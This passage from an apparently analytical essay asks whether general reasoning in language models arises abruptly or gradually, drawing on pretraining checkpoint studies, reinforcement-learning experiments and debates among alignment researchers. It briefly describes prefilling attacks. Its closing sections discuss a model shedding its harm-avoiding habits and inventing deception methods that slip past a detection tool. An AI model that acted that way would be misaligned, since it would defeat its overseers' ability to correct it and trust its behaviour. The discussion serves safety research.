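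The objection applies to any study that relies on a pass mark, including the study of the order in which skills appear, although that study makes no claim about how abruptly they do so. It is less of a problem for induction heads, which Aoyama and colleagues followed with four measures, including how strongly a head attends to the right token and where the model ranks that token among all possible next ones. All four changed abruptly at around the same time. Accuracy lagged slightly behind, because it doesn't change when the right token rises from last place to second.

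Wen and colleagues replied to the objection by scoring the same tests by the probability of the correct answer minus the probability of the shortcut answer. The switching remained. Their other checks deal with different explanations:

- On ten ordinary tests of sentiment, topics, arithmetic and general knowledge, the same models performed stably throughout training. The switching therefore isn't general noise in how the models take tests.
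- On most of the tests, the researchers compared the probabilities of set answers, so the swings don't come from a model phrasing its answer badly.
- One further training step hardly changed the answers, even when the step was very large. Averaging the weights of five saved stages reduced the switching but didn't remove it.
- The models had trained on 9 to 90 times as much text as a standard rule for the efficient use of computing power recommends, so a lack of training doesn't explain the results.

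The single-step test shows that the answers don't fluctuate from one step to the next, but it doesn't show how long a switch takes. OLMo3 32B went from 81 to 0 per cent between two saved checkpoints 20 billion tokens apart. That is only about 1 per cent of its training up to then, but the change could still have been gradual within that interval.

A small change inside the model can also make the score collapse to zero. All the questions in the subtraction test have the same form, and the same shortcut applies to each. If the general method and the shortcut are almost equally strong, a slight shift in their balance can reverse the answer to nearly every question at once. The score then shows which method is stronger, but not how far the balance has shifted.

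### Having a method and using it

OLMo3 32B could probably subtract throughout this period but sometimes followed the pattern instead. Its results on ordinary tests were stable, so it is unlikely to have forgotten how to subtract at 2.19 trillion tokens and learned again by 2.21 trillion.

Wen and colleagues explain this by suggesting that a model learns shallow circuits early in training, and general circuits then have to compete with them for limited capacity. The text the model has just seen may determine which circuits prevail. They tested this by continuing to train one checkpoint of OLMo3 32B separately on data that had favoured the general method on the subtraction test during the original training and on data that had favoured the pattern. Each selection made the model use the expected approach more consistently, while randomly chosen data left it switching between the two.

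This supports the claim that recent text affects which method a model uses, though only for one test and one starting point. The evidence for limited capacity is weaker. Larger models use general methods more often than smaller ones after the same amount of text, but not after the same amount of computation. Wen and colleagues also inferred the competing circuits from the models' answers.

Their account is in slight tension with Chang and colleagues' finding that sudden changes on single tokens were similar regardless of the order of the training text. The two results may concern different things, because for most tokens in ordinary text, a general method doesn't compete with an equally strong shortcut. Training one large model again with the text in a different order would show whether it switches at the same points.

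A model that switches to a general method on one test doesn't necessarily do so on others. In the first version of their work, from May 2026, Wen and colleagues measured how closely scores on different versions of the reversed-label test rose and fell together. The correlation was only 0.43 between two sets of film reviews, and below 0.1 between tests about sentiment and tests about topics. It was high only between reworded versions of the same material, where the shortcut was equally strong.

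These low correlations look more like the result of many separate contests between a general method and a local shortcut than of a single general reasoning algorithm switching on and off. With a single algorithm, performance should rise and fall on all the tests together. However, the correlations were higher in larger models, so models may come to work in a more unified way as they get larger.

The results also weaken the assumption that a model keeps using a general solution once it has one. In the small networks discussed earlier, a specialised solution could replace a general one, but this usually happened only once, and because the training data repeated. OLMo3 switched back and forth between the two kinds of solution even though its training text came in random order with no planned change in content. Researchers therefore can't use the first test a model passes to determine when it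 acquired a general method, or conclude from one failure that it lacks the method.

Simplicity also did not predict which method would come to dominate. Wen and colleagues calculated several measures of how complex a model's internal activity and gradients were at each stage. Some of these measures were strongly related to generalisation on one test but unrelated to it on another. When the model generalised well, it could look either simple or complex. In the small experiments on lists of rules, by contrast, a penalty on complexity accurately predicted when a network would specialise.

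The switching can also affect later training. Wen and colleagues took two saved versions of OLMo3 32B, one from 4.5 trillion tokens that did well across their tests and one from 4.9 trillion that did badly, and gave both the same further training. After training on mathematics, the earlier version scored 36.3 per cent on a set of difficult science questions and the later one 29.8 per cent. After general training that included some safety examples, the earlier version scored 53 per cent and the later one 21 per cent on a test of resistance to *prefilling attacks*, in which an attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer to get it to comply.

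The same safety training can therefore hold up better or worse depending on when pretraining stops, even if the loss and ordinary test scores don't predict this. But the researchers compared two stages they picked for being unusually good and unusually bad, plus a few nearby ones, so the comparison doesn't show how large the effect typically is.

The tests in all these studies are far simpler than the problems people now give the best models. Researchers can follow training this closely only when a developer publishes many intermediate versions of a model, and the largest model studied here has 70 billion parameters. Since larger models showed the same switching on harder tasks, a frontier model might use the general method reliably on all of these tests and still switch on problems that are difficult for it. The results cover only pretraining, before any reinforcement learning on reasoning.

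## Was reasoning acquired suddenly when models were trained on it directly?

The closest thing to a real test of the two arguments came when developers began to train language models directly on reasoning. They rewarded the models for solving problems whose answers a computer can check, and long, self-correcting reasoning became common. The models had already shown most of the habits behind this reasoning before that training, but only rarely. They improved over much of the training, although some habits and strategies appeared only at particular points.

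### A reward only for success

In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries many answers, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that earned a high reward. Here a program gives the reward by comparing the model's final answer with the known one, or by running its code against tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a widely used method called GRPO. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and the algorithm makes each answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below.

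If all 16 answers are wrong, none is better than the average, so training on that question does not move the model towards a correct answer. A model that solves a question once in ten attempts has an 81 per cent chance of at least one success in a group of 16, compared with 1.6 per cent for a model that solves it once in 1,000 attempts.

Long solutions have the same problem as the product model. If a solution takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time, it reaches the correct answer about once in a million attempts. The other attempts receive no reward, however close they come.

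Once successes begin, though, GRPO reinforces them strongly while they are rare. It divides each push by the spread of rewards in the group, so a single correct answer among 16 gets nearly four times the push that each correct answer gets when half are right. Learning could therefore be fast after a long wait.

### What happened to DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero in this way. It started from a *base model*, which has only been through pretraining, without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and its answers grew steadily longer.

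The model improved on easy problems first. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, its accuracy on the three easiest levels soon reached 90 to 95 per cent and stayed there. Its accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55 to 90 per cent.

Accuracy and answer length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the jump to that change, so the jump is not evidence that the parts of an ability suddenly combined.

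DeepSeek also reported an "aha moment". Partway through an algebra problem, an intermediate version of the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back over its work. The model hardly used the word "wait" early in training, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and much more after step 8,000.

Reflection as a whole changed more gradually. DeepSeek counted ten words that suggest reflection, including "mistake", "verify" and "check", and their number rose five- to sevenfold during training. Some of this rise may be due to longer answers. The surge in "wait" also came around the time the length limit changed, which may have contributed to it.

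### Reflection before reinforcement learning

DeepSeek's base model already reflected on its work before reinforcement learning. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave it 500 mathematics questions and found answers containing "Aha", "wait" and proposals to verify the problem. Nearly all the base models they tested behaved similarly. All of these models could find some correct answers within eight attempts, so reinforcement learning had successes to reward from the start.

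DeepSeek-R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but Liu and colleagues found that answers with reflection weren't necessarily more accurate. Reflective words are therefore a poor measure of reasoning ability.

Answer length is an imperfect measure too. GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the training update by its length, so a long wrong answer gets a weaker penalty per token than a short one. This can make wrong answers grow longer even if the extra text doesn't help. When Liu and colleagues removed this bias, their models used fewer tokens and reasoned about as well.

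Other researchers have looked for reflection during pretraining. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) gave partly trained models misleading reasoning followed by "Wait," and measured whether they could recover. This ability appeared consistently during pretraining. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found that a small pretrained Qwen model reflected far less often than a version trained on the output of a reasoning model, but the pretrained model's internal activity already differed between reflective and unreflective states.

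Newer base models might reflect on their own reasoning because their pretraining text includes the output of earlier reasoning models. To rule this out, DeepSeek ran about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before the first reasoning model. It scored 22.3 per cent on the AIME, compared with 7.9 per cent for the version that Qwen's developers had trained to follow instructions. Models can therefore improve a good deal without examples from other reasoning models.

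At larger scales, some habits may still first appear during reinforcement learning. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) mentions a report that self-verification emerged in a model with about a trillion parameters, but notes that the report doesn't give how often the base model used the reflective wording. Without that figure, one can't tell whether reinforcement learning created the habit or made an existing one more common.

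### Do the components have to exist first?

The clearest test uses Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on this game. Both began with similarly low scores and received the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning, but Qwen finished at about 60 per cent and Llama at about 30.

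The researchers looked for four habits in the models' answers:

- **Verification:** checking a result.
- **Backtracking:** abandoning an approach that isn't working.
- **Subgoal setting:** dividing the problem into smaller ones.
- **Backward chaining:** working back from the target.

Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four behaviors much more often than Llama. Around step 30 of reinforcement learning, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate as verification and backtracking increased. This is closer to a sudden combination of behaviors than anything in the DeepSeek results, but it came after only a short delay, in a model that already showed those behaviors.

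Gandhi and colleagues then trained Llama briefly on example solutions that contained the missing habits, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now matched or exceeded Qwen. The examples worked equally well when all their final answers were wrong, so Llama was not just benefiting from correct solutions. Examples with empty reasoning, or with meaningless filler of the same length, left its score at about 30 to 35 per cent.

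When the examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking, but the model used the other two less. In another experiment, Llama matched Qwen's improvement after extra pretraining on mathematical web pages chosen for these habits.

These results are good evidence that missing components can limit a model's progress, though only for one game and two small models. They fit the earlier finding that a network learns an ability much sooner if the parts of that ability are useful on their own. Pretraining rewards checking and backtracking wherever they help to predict text, so the model doesn't have to discover them by chance during reinforcement learning.

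The necessary components may include more than these habits. In DeepSeek's early experiments, base models with 7 and 16 billion parameters didn't improve meaningfully on the AIME, and their answers became longer but repetitive. Larger models improved substantially, but so did the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-Math, so size isn't the only thing that matters.

### Does training only sharpen what the base model can do?

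If a base model already solves a problem occasionally, reinforcement learning may only make it do so more reliably. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any succeeded. This measure is called *pass@k*, where *k* is the number of attempts.

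The models trained on reasoning solved more problems than their base models when both had one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. On the AIME, a base model could solve nearly every problem that its trained version could.

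Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's answers to 25 hard problems it had solved, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. The test can also detect when training expands the range of problems a model can solve, since a model they examined that was trained on a stronger model's written reasoning beat its base model at every number of attempts.

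*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites a finding by Venhoff and colleagues that reasoning models mainly learn *when* to use behaviours that the base model already has. It also cites Wang and colleagues, who recovered much of the gain from reinforcement learning by starting a base model's answer with a short cue, such as "Alright" for Qwen3. According to the paper's own title, reinforcement learning adds a few decisions that the base model would not make.

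But an ability can be present by this measure and still be of little use. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average. With 1,024 attempts, it almost certainly succeeds at least once. If training raises its success rate to 50 per cent, the model succeeds 50 times as often, but its pass@1024 score hardly changes. Sharpening can therefore produce a large and even abrupt change in how a model behaves.

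Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to the methods in use at the time and left open whether a model could surpass its base model with much more training.

### Combining old skills into new ones

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, suspected that such tests fail to reveal new skills because base models can already solve most of the problems. They invented a task that no model could have seen. It used 25 functions with meaningless names, such as "func_16", that each change a string of letters, for example by removing the vowels.

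Researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each function separately. Then they hid the definitions and used reinforcement learning only on problems that applied two functions in a row. On functions that hadn't appeared in this second stage, the model's accuracy rose from 5 to about 30 per cent for chains of three functions, and from 1 to 15 per cent for chains of four.

Reinforcement learning on single functions alone was not enough to teach a model to chain them. The model reached about 90 per cent accuracy on single functions, but stayed below 25 per cent on chains of two and near zero on longer ones. Before it was trained on chains, most of its wrong answers to three-function problems came from handling only part of the chain. After that training, this error disappeared, and most of the remaining mistakes were in applying a single function.

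Even with the new skill, the model solved only 64 per cent of two-function chains, which is what one would expect if it applied each function correctly 80 per cent of the time. At that rate it should have solved 51 per cent of three-function chains, but it solved fewer than a third.

On easy problems, Yuan and colleagues found that the advantage from training shrank as the number of attempts grew, the same pattern Yue and colleagues saw. On hard problems, the advantage grew with more attempts, rising for chains of five functions from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024.

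Sharpening and composition may be less opposed than they seem. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can create complex abilities by improving simpler steps that a model can already perform. In the earlier example of a 20-step solution, raising the success rate of each step from 50 to 90 per cent raises the success rate of the whole solution from one in a million to 12 per cent. Before training, a model given 1,024 attempts would have only about a one in a thousand chance of solving the problem at least once. By that measure the ability is new, although training only improved steps the model could already perform.

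### How quickly new strategies form

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built a puzzle in which they could check every step, so that they could see new strategies develop. They trained a small transformer from scratch to rewrite strings with simple rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a long string to the correct single letter.

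The model had only 256 tokens to do this. In the harder problems, the shortest solution that used one rule at a time didn't fit, so the model had to combine rules. For example, it could combine the two rules above to turn "bae" directly into "a". Its pretraining data contained no such shortcuts.

Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 17.5 per cent of 80 test problems, and none of the 32 hardest, given 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards it could solve problems at the hardest levels within 16 attempts. The token limit may exaggerate the improvement, because the original model might have solved more problems with a higher limit.

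The model's shift from single steps to shortcuts came late but was gradual. At first, training strengthened the single steps. Shortcuts began to spread around training step 5,000 and overtook single steps around training step 12,500, so the shift took longer than the period before it. The model kept finding new shortcuts throughout training and increasingly reused old ones. It built up its strategies over time, though it may have learned individual shortcuts suddenly.

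Abdulsalam and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with *rejection fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate its own successful answers. Imitation improved the model faster at first but then stalled. The model learned to copy everything in a successful answer, including invalid steps that happened to do no harm, whereas reinforcement learning also discouraged steps that were common in failed answers. Imitation also worked poorly in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, reaching at most 2.6 per cent on three-function chains.

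### How much preparation does a model need?

A model that knows the separate steps can't always learn to combine them through reinforcement learning. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often the pretraining data contained several shortening steps in a row. When such sequences were rare, the model never reliably developed shortcuts. It also didn't develop them normally when the data contained the usual number of shortening steps but they were scattered among other steps. The model needed some practice carrying out steps in a row, though not in the shortcuts themselves.

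*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar requirement. Its models had to solve chains of small algebra problems, using each result in the next problem. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems helped considerably if the model had already seen examples of two-problem chains. Otherwise it didn't help at all, even though the model could solve the individual problems.

This seems to conflict with Yuan and colleagues' result, but their model was trained on chains of two during reinforcement learning. A model that starts with chains of three to five succeeds by accident much less often, so there may have been almost nothing to reward. Yuan and colleagues' model had also already had ordinary pretraining and instruction training, which probably included many other multi-step tasks.

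*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) gives more reason for scepticism. Ma and Anand trained four models with 4 to 32 billion parameters to write small programs. A handful of worked examples taught the models to combine operations, as long as no shortcut could solve the examples. Ten times as many examples had no effect when they allowed shortcuts. Reinforcement learning preserved the ability but didn't extend it to longer combinations.

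| Study | Practice with sequences beforehand | Reinforcement learning on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | None with these functions | Single functions | Almost no gain on longer chains |
| Yuan and colleagues | None with these functions | Chains of two | Gains on chains of three and more |
| *Select and Improve* | None | Chains of three to five | No gain |
| *Select and Improve* | Chains of two | Chains of three to five | Large gains |
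| Abdulsalam and colleagues | Runs of single steps | Strings too long to solve step by step | New shortcuts |
| Ma and Anand | Worked combinations | Program writing | No longer combinations |

In all these experiments, the model learned the component skills before the new ability. The studies disagree about how well it must also be able to combine them beforehand. Reinforcement learning may appear to create an ability or only to strengthen one, depending partly on how often the model succeeds by chance at the start, which depends on the length of the first problems it sees.

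### How widely the improvement transfers

If training produced a general way of combining skills, it should help on tasks outside the training. Yuan and colleagues tested this by teaching a model the basic skills of Countdown and then using reinforcement learning only on the string functions. Its accuracy on Countdown problems with three numbers was 35 per cent, compared with 17 per cent without reinforcement learning and about 20 per cent after it was applied to single functions. With four numbers, its accuracy was only about 6 per cent. A model that had learned to combine string functions but lacked the basic Countdown skills failed completely.

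Abdulsalam and colleagues found narrower transfer in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model with 4 billion parameters. They trained it to simplify logical circuits, again with a limit on the length of its answers. It learned shortcuts that worked with new variable names. On 7 of 9 circuits, it also correctly used a shortcut that the training had never required, simplifying "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" to "X", since the part in brackets is always false. This shortcut closely resembles the ones the model had practised.

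Transfer also depends on the training tasks. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on tasks that combine skills also improved the individual skills, but training on the individual skills alone may not be enough for the combined tasks.

*OMEGA* (2025) found the same limit in mathematics. After reinforcement learning on separate skills, models often scored above 69 per cent on each, but they almost always failed on problems that required combining two of them. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that required a new strategy. If the training had activated a single general reasoning algorithm, a model that had learned two skills should have been able to combine them without further training.

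## Is general reasoning built step by step or assembled at once?

The experiments on combining skills have different implications for general reasoning depending on whether it is a single algorithm or a collection of methods. A single algorithm that a system either has or lacks might arrive in one step, late in training, but there may be no such step if general reasoning is a collection of methods that improve separately. People who disagree about this have argued mostly from analogies with computing and human evolution, and the formal results on how networks learn limit what we can conclude from those analogies.

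### A property with no halfway point

In *A case for the least forgiving take on alignment* (2023), Thane Ruthenis argues that a system is either generally intelligent or not, with nothing in between. His main analogy is *Turing-completeness*, the ability to carry out any computation given enough time and memory. A pocket calculator lacks this ability, and making it faster wouldn't help. He also points to probability theory, where a few simple requirements for consistent reasoning leave only one set of rules. There might likewise be only one way to be generally capable.

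On this account, a generally intelligent system can plan with new concepts as soon as it forms them. Ruthenis gives the example of a person who has forgotten tic-tac-toe, hears the rules and has an hour to think. The person would soon see, without trial and error, that the centre square is valuable. Ruthenis believes other animals lack this ability and have to learn what to do with a new thing by encountering it.

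A system wouldn't necessarily become powerful as soon as it had this core. Ruthenis distinguishes a *mechanistic* discontinuity, when the core forms inside the system, from a later jump in what the system can visibly do. At first the core might have little computing power, and older habits might usually override it. He notes that humans lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years after their brains reached modern size.

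The interval between the two events would be a good time to study the core safely, but he expects people to miss it. While the core has little influence, safety methods that ignore it will work well, and methods aimed at it will look like wasted effort. Testing the system from outside may not reveal the core, because a system with a huge stock of ready-made methods can solve almost any problem testers think of. Researchers would need tools that could find the core inside the network. In *Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?*, he compares this period to the stage of a disease before symptoms appear.

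A commenter on Ruthenis's essay replied that even very simple systems cross the threshold for Turing-completeness, and that crossing it doesn't make useful programs any easier to find. If general intelligence is similar, neural networks may have crossed its threshold decades ago, and progress since then has come from accumulating better knowledge and methods.

Ruthenis answered that the core is useful only to a system that already has a rich model of the world and many learned methods. This suggests that the core would be learned late in training, since its signal would be weak until the system had both. But a model of the world can be more or less rich, so the core could also become useful gradually.

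### Where Yudkowsky and Soares differ

Ruthenis offers his account to explain a pessimism he shares with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He warns that he doesn't speak for them. Yudkowsky and Soares make a weaker claim about generality in their own writings.

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky writes that a relatively simple core structure explains why complicated thinking machines work. This is compatible with a system having only part of that structure. Soares compares good reasoning to a well that systems slide into, and adds that they needn't slide very far to do impressive things. In his view, humans reason much better than chimpanzees but are still far from perfectly lawful.

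Their later writing contradicts Ruthenis. In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that generality "isn't all-or-nothing" and that human intelligence isn't universal. The chess computer Deep Blue couldn't play checkers. The methods behind AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, also worked for chess and Atari video games, but couldn't fetch milk from a shop.

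Yudkowsky and Soares do expect sudden changes, but they think a smooth process can cause them. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the same supplement, gives the example of a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose a reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons, and each neutron produces an average of 0.99 new ones. After 1,000 generations, almost certainly none are left. If the average is 1.01, there are about 21 million. The physics is the same in both cases, and the average can pass smoothly from one value to the other.

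They see human intelligence in a similar way. Our brains are three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and have no special module for engineering. Our ancestors' brains improved slightly at each step, yet a large gap in ability opened up quickly by evolutionary standards.

The entry *General intelligence* on the website Arbital describes the human advantage as some mixture of new algorithms, improvements to old ones, bigger brains and other resources. It treats the speed of AI progress as a separate question. So a person can believe that many kinds of thinking share a common core and still expect a network to build that core gradually.

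### Methods that improve one at a time

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra expected coding models to take over increasingly complex parts of an AI researcher's work, perhaps quite rapidly, by improving at things they could already do. She didn't expect a moment when little is happening and then something "snaps into place". She was discussing this with someone who considered the ability to automate AI research a clear example of a deep core of intelligence, since it would make many other abilities easier to acquire.

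In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, a discussion with Kaarel Hänni and Dmitry Vaintrob, Lucius Bushnaq suggests how general intelligence could work before it is sophisticated. He recalls that in 2020 he couldn't have written down any practical algorithm for it. The deepest puzzle seemed to be how a system generalises from old data to new at all, which deep learning turned out to do. His tentative explanation is that far more settings of a network's weights produce simple functions than complicated ones, so training tends to find simple patterns that also hold for new data.

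A thinker also needs rules for choosing what to think about next, and Bushnaq believes these can start out crude. The thinker might memorise what worked in a similar-looking case, and later find a more general rule that covers several cases. Formal logic could develop late in this process, in a mind that already worked reasonably well without it. He doubts that the advanced rules share a core insight.

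If Bushnaq is right, a model could benefit from each small improvement in its reasoning, and the very long waits in the product model would disappear. But his account doesn't establish that every such improvement helps the model predict the training text.

Hänni argues that there is no final formula for thinking, just as there is none for mathematics. People keep inventing new ways to think, such as language, writing, proof and the scientific method, and Hänni expects this to continue indefinitely. Some future inventions might matter as much as language did. To understand a great deal quickly, a mind would have to keep changing how it thinks at every level.

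On this view, a system never finishes acquiring general reasoning, though each new way of thinking could still arrive suddenly. Hänni's example is the wheel, a simple idea that people found by thinking but that has been hard for evolution to find. Similarly, simple algebra solves parity more easily than gradient descent does. Hänni therefore doubts that gradient descent could invent most mathematical concepts directly, but accepts that it might produce a system that could.

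### What training can reach

Vaintrob adds a constraint that applies to all these views. Gradient descent changes a network a little at a time, so it finds good solutions that are close to what the network already does. A network can learn an algorithm only if a path of such small changes leads from a typical starting point to the finished algorithm. Vaintrob calls this path a "learning story", and the simplest or most efficient algorithm may not have one.

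He too uses parity as his example. Training can't find the most efficient solution, but a network that had already learned some language and logic could solve the problem by a longer route. He expects the algorithms networks learn to be more modular than the best possible ones, because separate pieces are easier to learn. Training can then sometimes turn a clumsy modular algorithm into a better one.

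Even if general reasoning is all-or-nothing once complete, a network need not acquire it all at once. In the product model, small rewards for the separate parts removed most of the wait without changing the finished ability. To predict how a network will acquire general reasoning, we need to know what the training data reward along the way, which the analogy with Turing-completeness leaves out.

A real network can also approximate an all-or-nothing property. Suppose a universal method of reasoning is a series of simple steps, and a network gets some fraction of them wrong. If one error ruins the result, the longest chain the network completes half the time is roughly 0.69 divided by its per-step error rate.

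| Errors per step | Longest chain completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 7 steps |
| 1% | about 69 steps |
| 0.1% | about 693 steps |

Only a network that never made errors would have the ideal property, but each reduction in errors would make the network more useful.

An algorithm that has a learning story isn't necessarily learned at a steady pace. In the product model, the ability appeared fairly abruptly even when its parts were rewarded separately, and one large leap can take up most of the training time. Vaintrob's point therefore rules out some algorithms but doesn't show that the rest are learned gradually.

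Ruthenis compares the moment when the machinery of general intelligence "snaps together" to grokking. But in the network that Nanda and colleagues examined, the general algorithm grew gradually, and only the test results changed abruptly. The experiment is therefore not an example of the abrupt change in mechanism that Ruthenis expects.

### What progress up to late 2026 shows

In 2023, Ruthenis judged that language models were not generally intelligent. If we tell a model that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and ask for 3 + vulpnftj, it answers 2. He thought it did this by putting the nonsense word into a method it already had for handling variables. He believed models contained a vast tree of such methods, including very abstract ones, but couldn't create new ones. He noted that they had made no scientific breakthroughs.

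In October 2026, OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settled two other central conjectures in mathematical analysis. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long skilled humans need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In November 2026, it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its tasks, which are mostly software. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

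These results are hard to reconcile with Ruthenis's position, because he also argued that a system without general intelligence wouldn't contribute novel results. Either today's models have the core and it arrived without the dramatic jump he predicted, or they lack it and can do original mathematics anyway.

He could reply that the core is present but still weak, which his account allows. Or he could say that proving an existing conjecture is a lesser achievement than inventing a new field of science, which he named as definitive proof of general intelligence. But he expected only a strongly superintelligent system to pass that test, so we can't use it to determine whether an earlier system has a weak core. His view predicts less about visible abilities as it accommodates more kinds of success.

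In *A Bear Case*, written around the time of GPT-4.5, Ruthenis still expected that no known way of improving AI would be enough to reach general intelligence. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* sets out the remaining possibilities, all of which are consistent with the smooth progress so far. Language models may already be generally intelligent and on a continuous path to superintelligence. They may instead become generally intelligent later, at a discontinuity. Or the approach may never produce general intelligence, although the models might still automate research on themselves.

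Progress has also been uneven across fields. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, discusses OpenAI's advances in mathematics alongside evidence that AI still struggles to run a business. A single core of reasoning could produce this pattern if the system lacked something else needed to run a business, such as long-term memory. Separate methods that improve at different rates would also produce it.

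METR's trend supports Cotra's expectation about progress from one model to the next, but it can't show how any one model learned because it includes only results from after each model's training. If a company released a new model every two months, then at METR's rate each one would handle tasks about 1.5 times as long as its predecessor's. The trend would look the same whether each model acquired its abilities steadily or in a single jump halfway through training. Researchers would have to test versions of the same model saved during training to tell these cases apart.

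### Could the change come after training?

Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on human evolution as a precedent. Natural selection improved our ancestors slowly, and then humans gained abilities far faster than evolution could have produced them. Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that this speedup happened for a reason that doesn't apply to AI.

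Before culture, almost everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Pope estimates that a human brain makes about 1.2 billion small updates in a 20-year generation, assuming two per second. Evolution makes one update in that time. Even if people pass on only one ten-thousandth of what they learn to the next generation, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes. On this account, our ancestors' brains improved smoothly, and the sudden change came when our ancestors found a way to pass on what they had learned.

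Pope thinks AI developers have no such untapped reserve. They already spend most of their computing power on training large models directly, rather than on searching for better learning procedures, as evolution did. He accepts that progress could still become very fast if AI systems improved AI research or collected their own training data. But he expects either change to be less abrupt than the rise of culture, and thinks researchers can study early versions of both in current systems.

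Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor analogy for AI training but thinks he leaves out much of what made human progress possible. People pass on ideas, but they also select the good ones and keep building on them. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, despite receiving no new data.

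AlphaZero, a game-playing program, could improve at chess in a similar way, because the rules always determine who has won. Most subjects have no rules that settle whether an answer is right. Byrnes argues that people can still make progress because they can tell whether ideas make sense and fit together, and this judgement improves with practice. An AI system that could do the same in any subject might go far beyond its training data.

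Pope answers that a system can teach itself only where it is better at judging its results than at producing them. He also sees the need for new experimental data as an important limit on progress. Byrnes replies that some scientists learn far more than others from the same amount of measurement, so counting an AI system's experiments wouldn't show how much it had learned.

When Byrnes wrote, he thought public models didn't yet do all of this to any significant degree. A model might notice a mistake during a conversation, but noticing it wouldn't permanently change what the model knew. He expected the transition to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years. The 2026 mathematical results are only partial evidence on his question, because software can check proofs but can't check a military strategy or an economic theory in the same way.

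If Byrnes is right, the order in which gradient descent learns things doesn't settle whether AI will change abruptly. A model could gradually learn to reason during training and still change quickly later, once it can build on its own discoveries.

### When a model learns its values

If general reasoning appears late in *pretraining*, it still comes before most of a model's training in values. It would be more worrying if general reasoning developed during later training on difficult problems, or while the system was learning on its own, after developers had finished shaping its values.

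Ruthenis describes how values could then lose their influence. Suppose a model has learned to reject plans that harm people, but recognises harm only when it thinks about a plan in certain ways. If it develops new concepts, it might think about a harmful plan in a way that doesn't trigger the habit. It might also decide to get rid of the habit, as a person might go to therapy to overcome a phobia. He accepts that the original values could survive this process, but thinks even strong ones might not.

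If reasoning develops step by step, developers have more chances to notice and correct such failures while the system is still limited. Hänni's view implies that they could never safely stop checking, because a system might keep finding new ways to think.

Learning values and reasoning together doesn't guarantee that the values are right. Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's list that training corrects false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, whereas two different goals can lead to the same behaviour throughout training. The loss is then the same for both goals, so it provides no signal in favour of the intended one. Many kinds of task, by contrast, provide a signal for accurate reasoning. Soares makes the same point when he calls the goal that good reasoning serves a "free parameter". This problem would remain even if a model learned to reason early and gradually.

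Pope and another researcher, Beren Millidge, are more optimistic. As Byrnes summarises their case, it is usually easier to know what people want than how to achieve it. Someone with no idea how to create a super-plague can still be firmly against creating one. A model could likewise learn a preference before it had the relevant ability, and the preference would guide it once it gained that ability. Byrnes thinks this depends on whether the preference is robust enough to survive as the system discovers new ideas and options.

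### Whether earlier safety tests still apply

If a model acquires general reasoning abruptly, tests run before the change may be weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards. Ruthenis gives the example of a tool that detects a model's known methods of deception. A model that could invent new methods might deceive people without setting off the tool.

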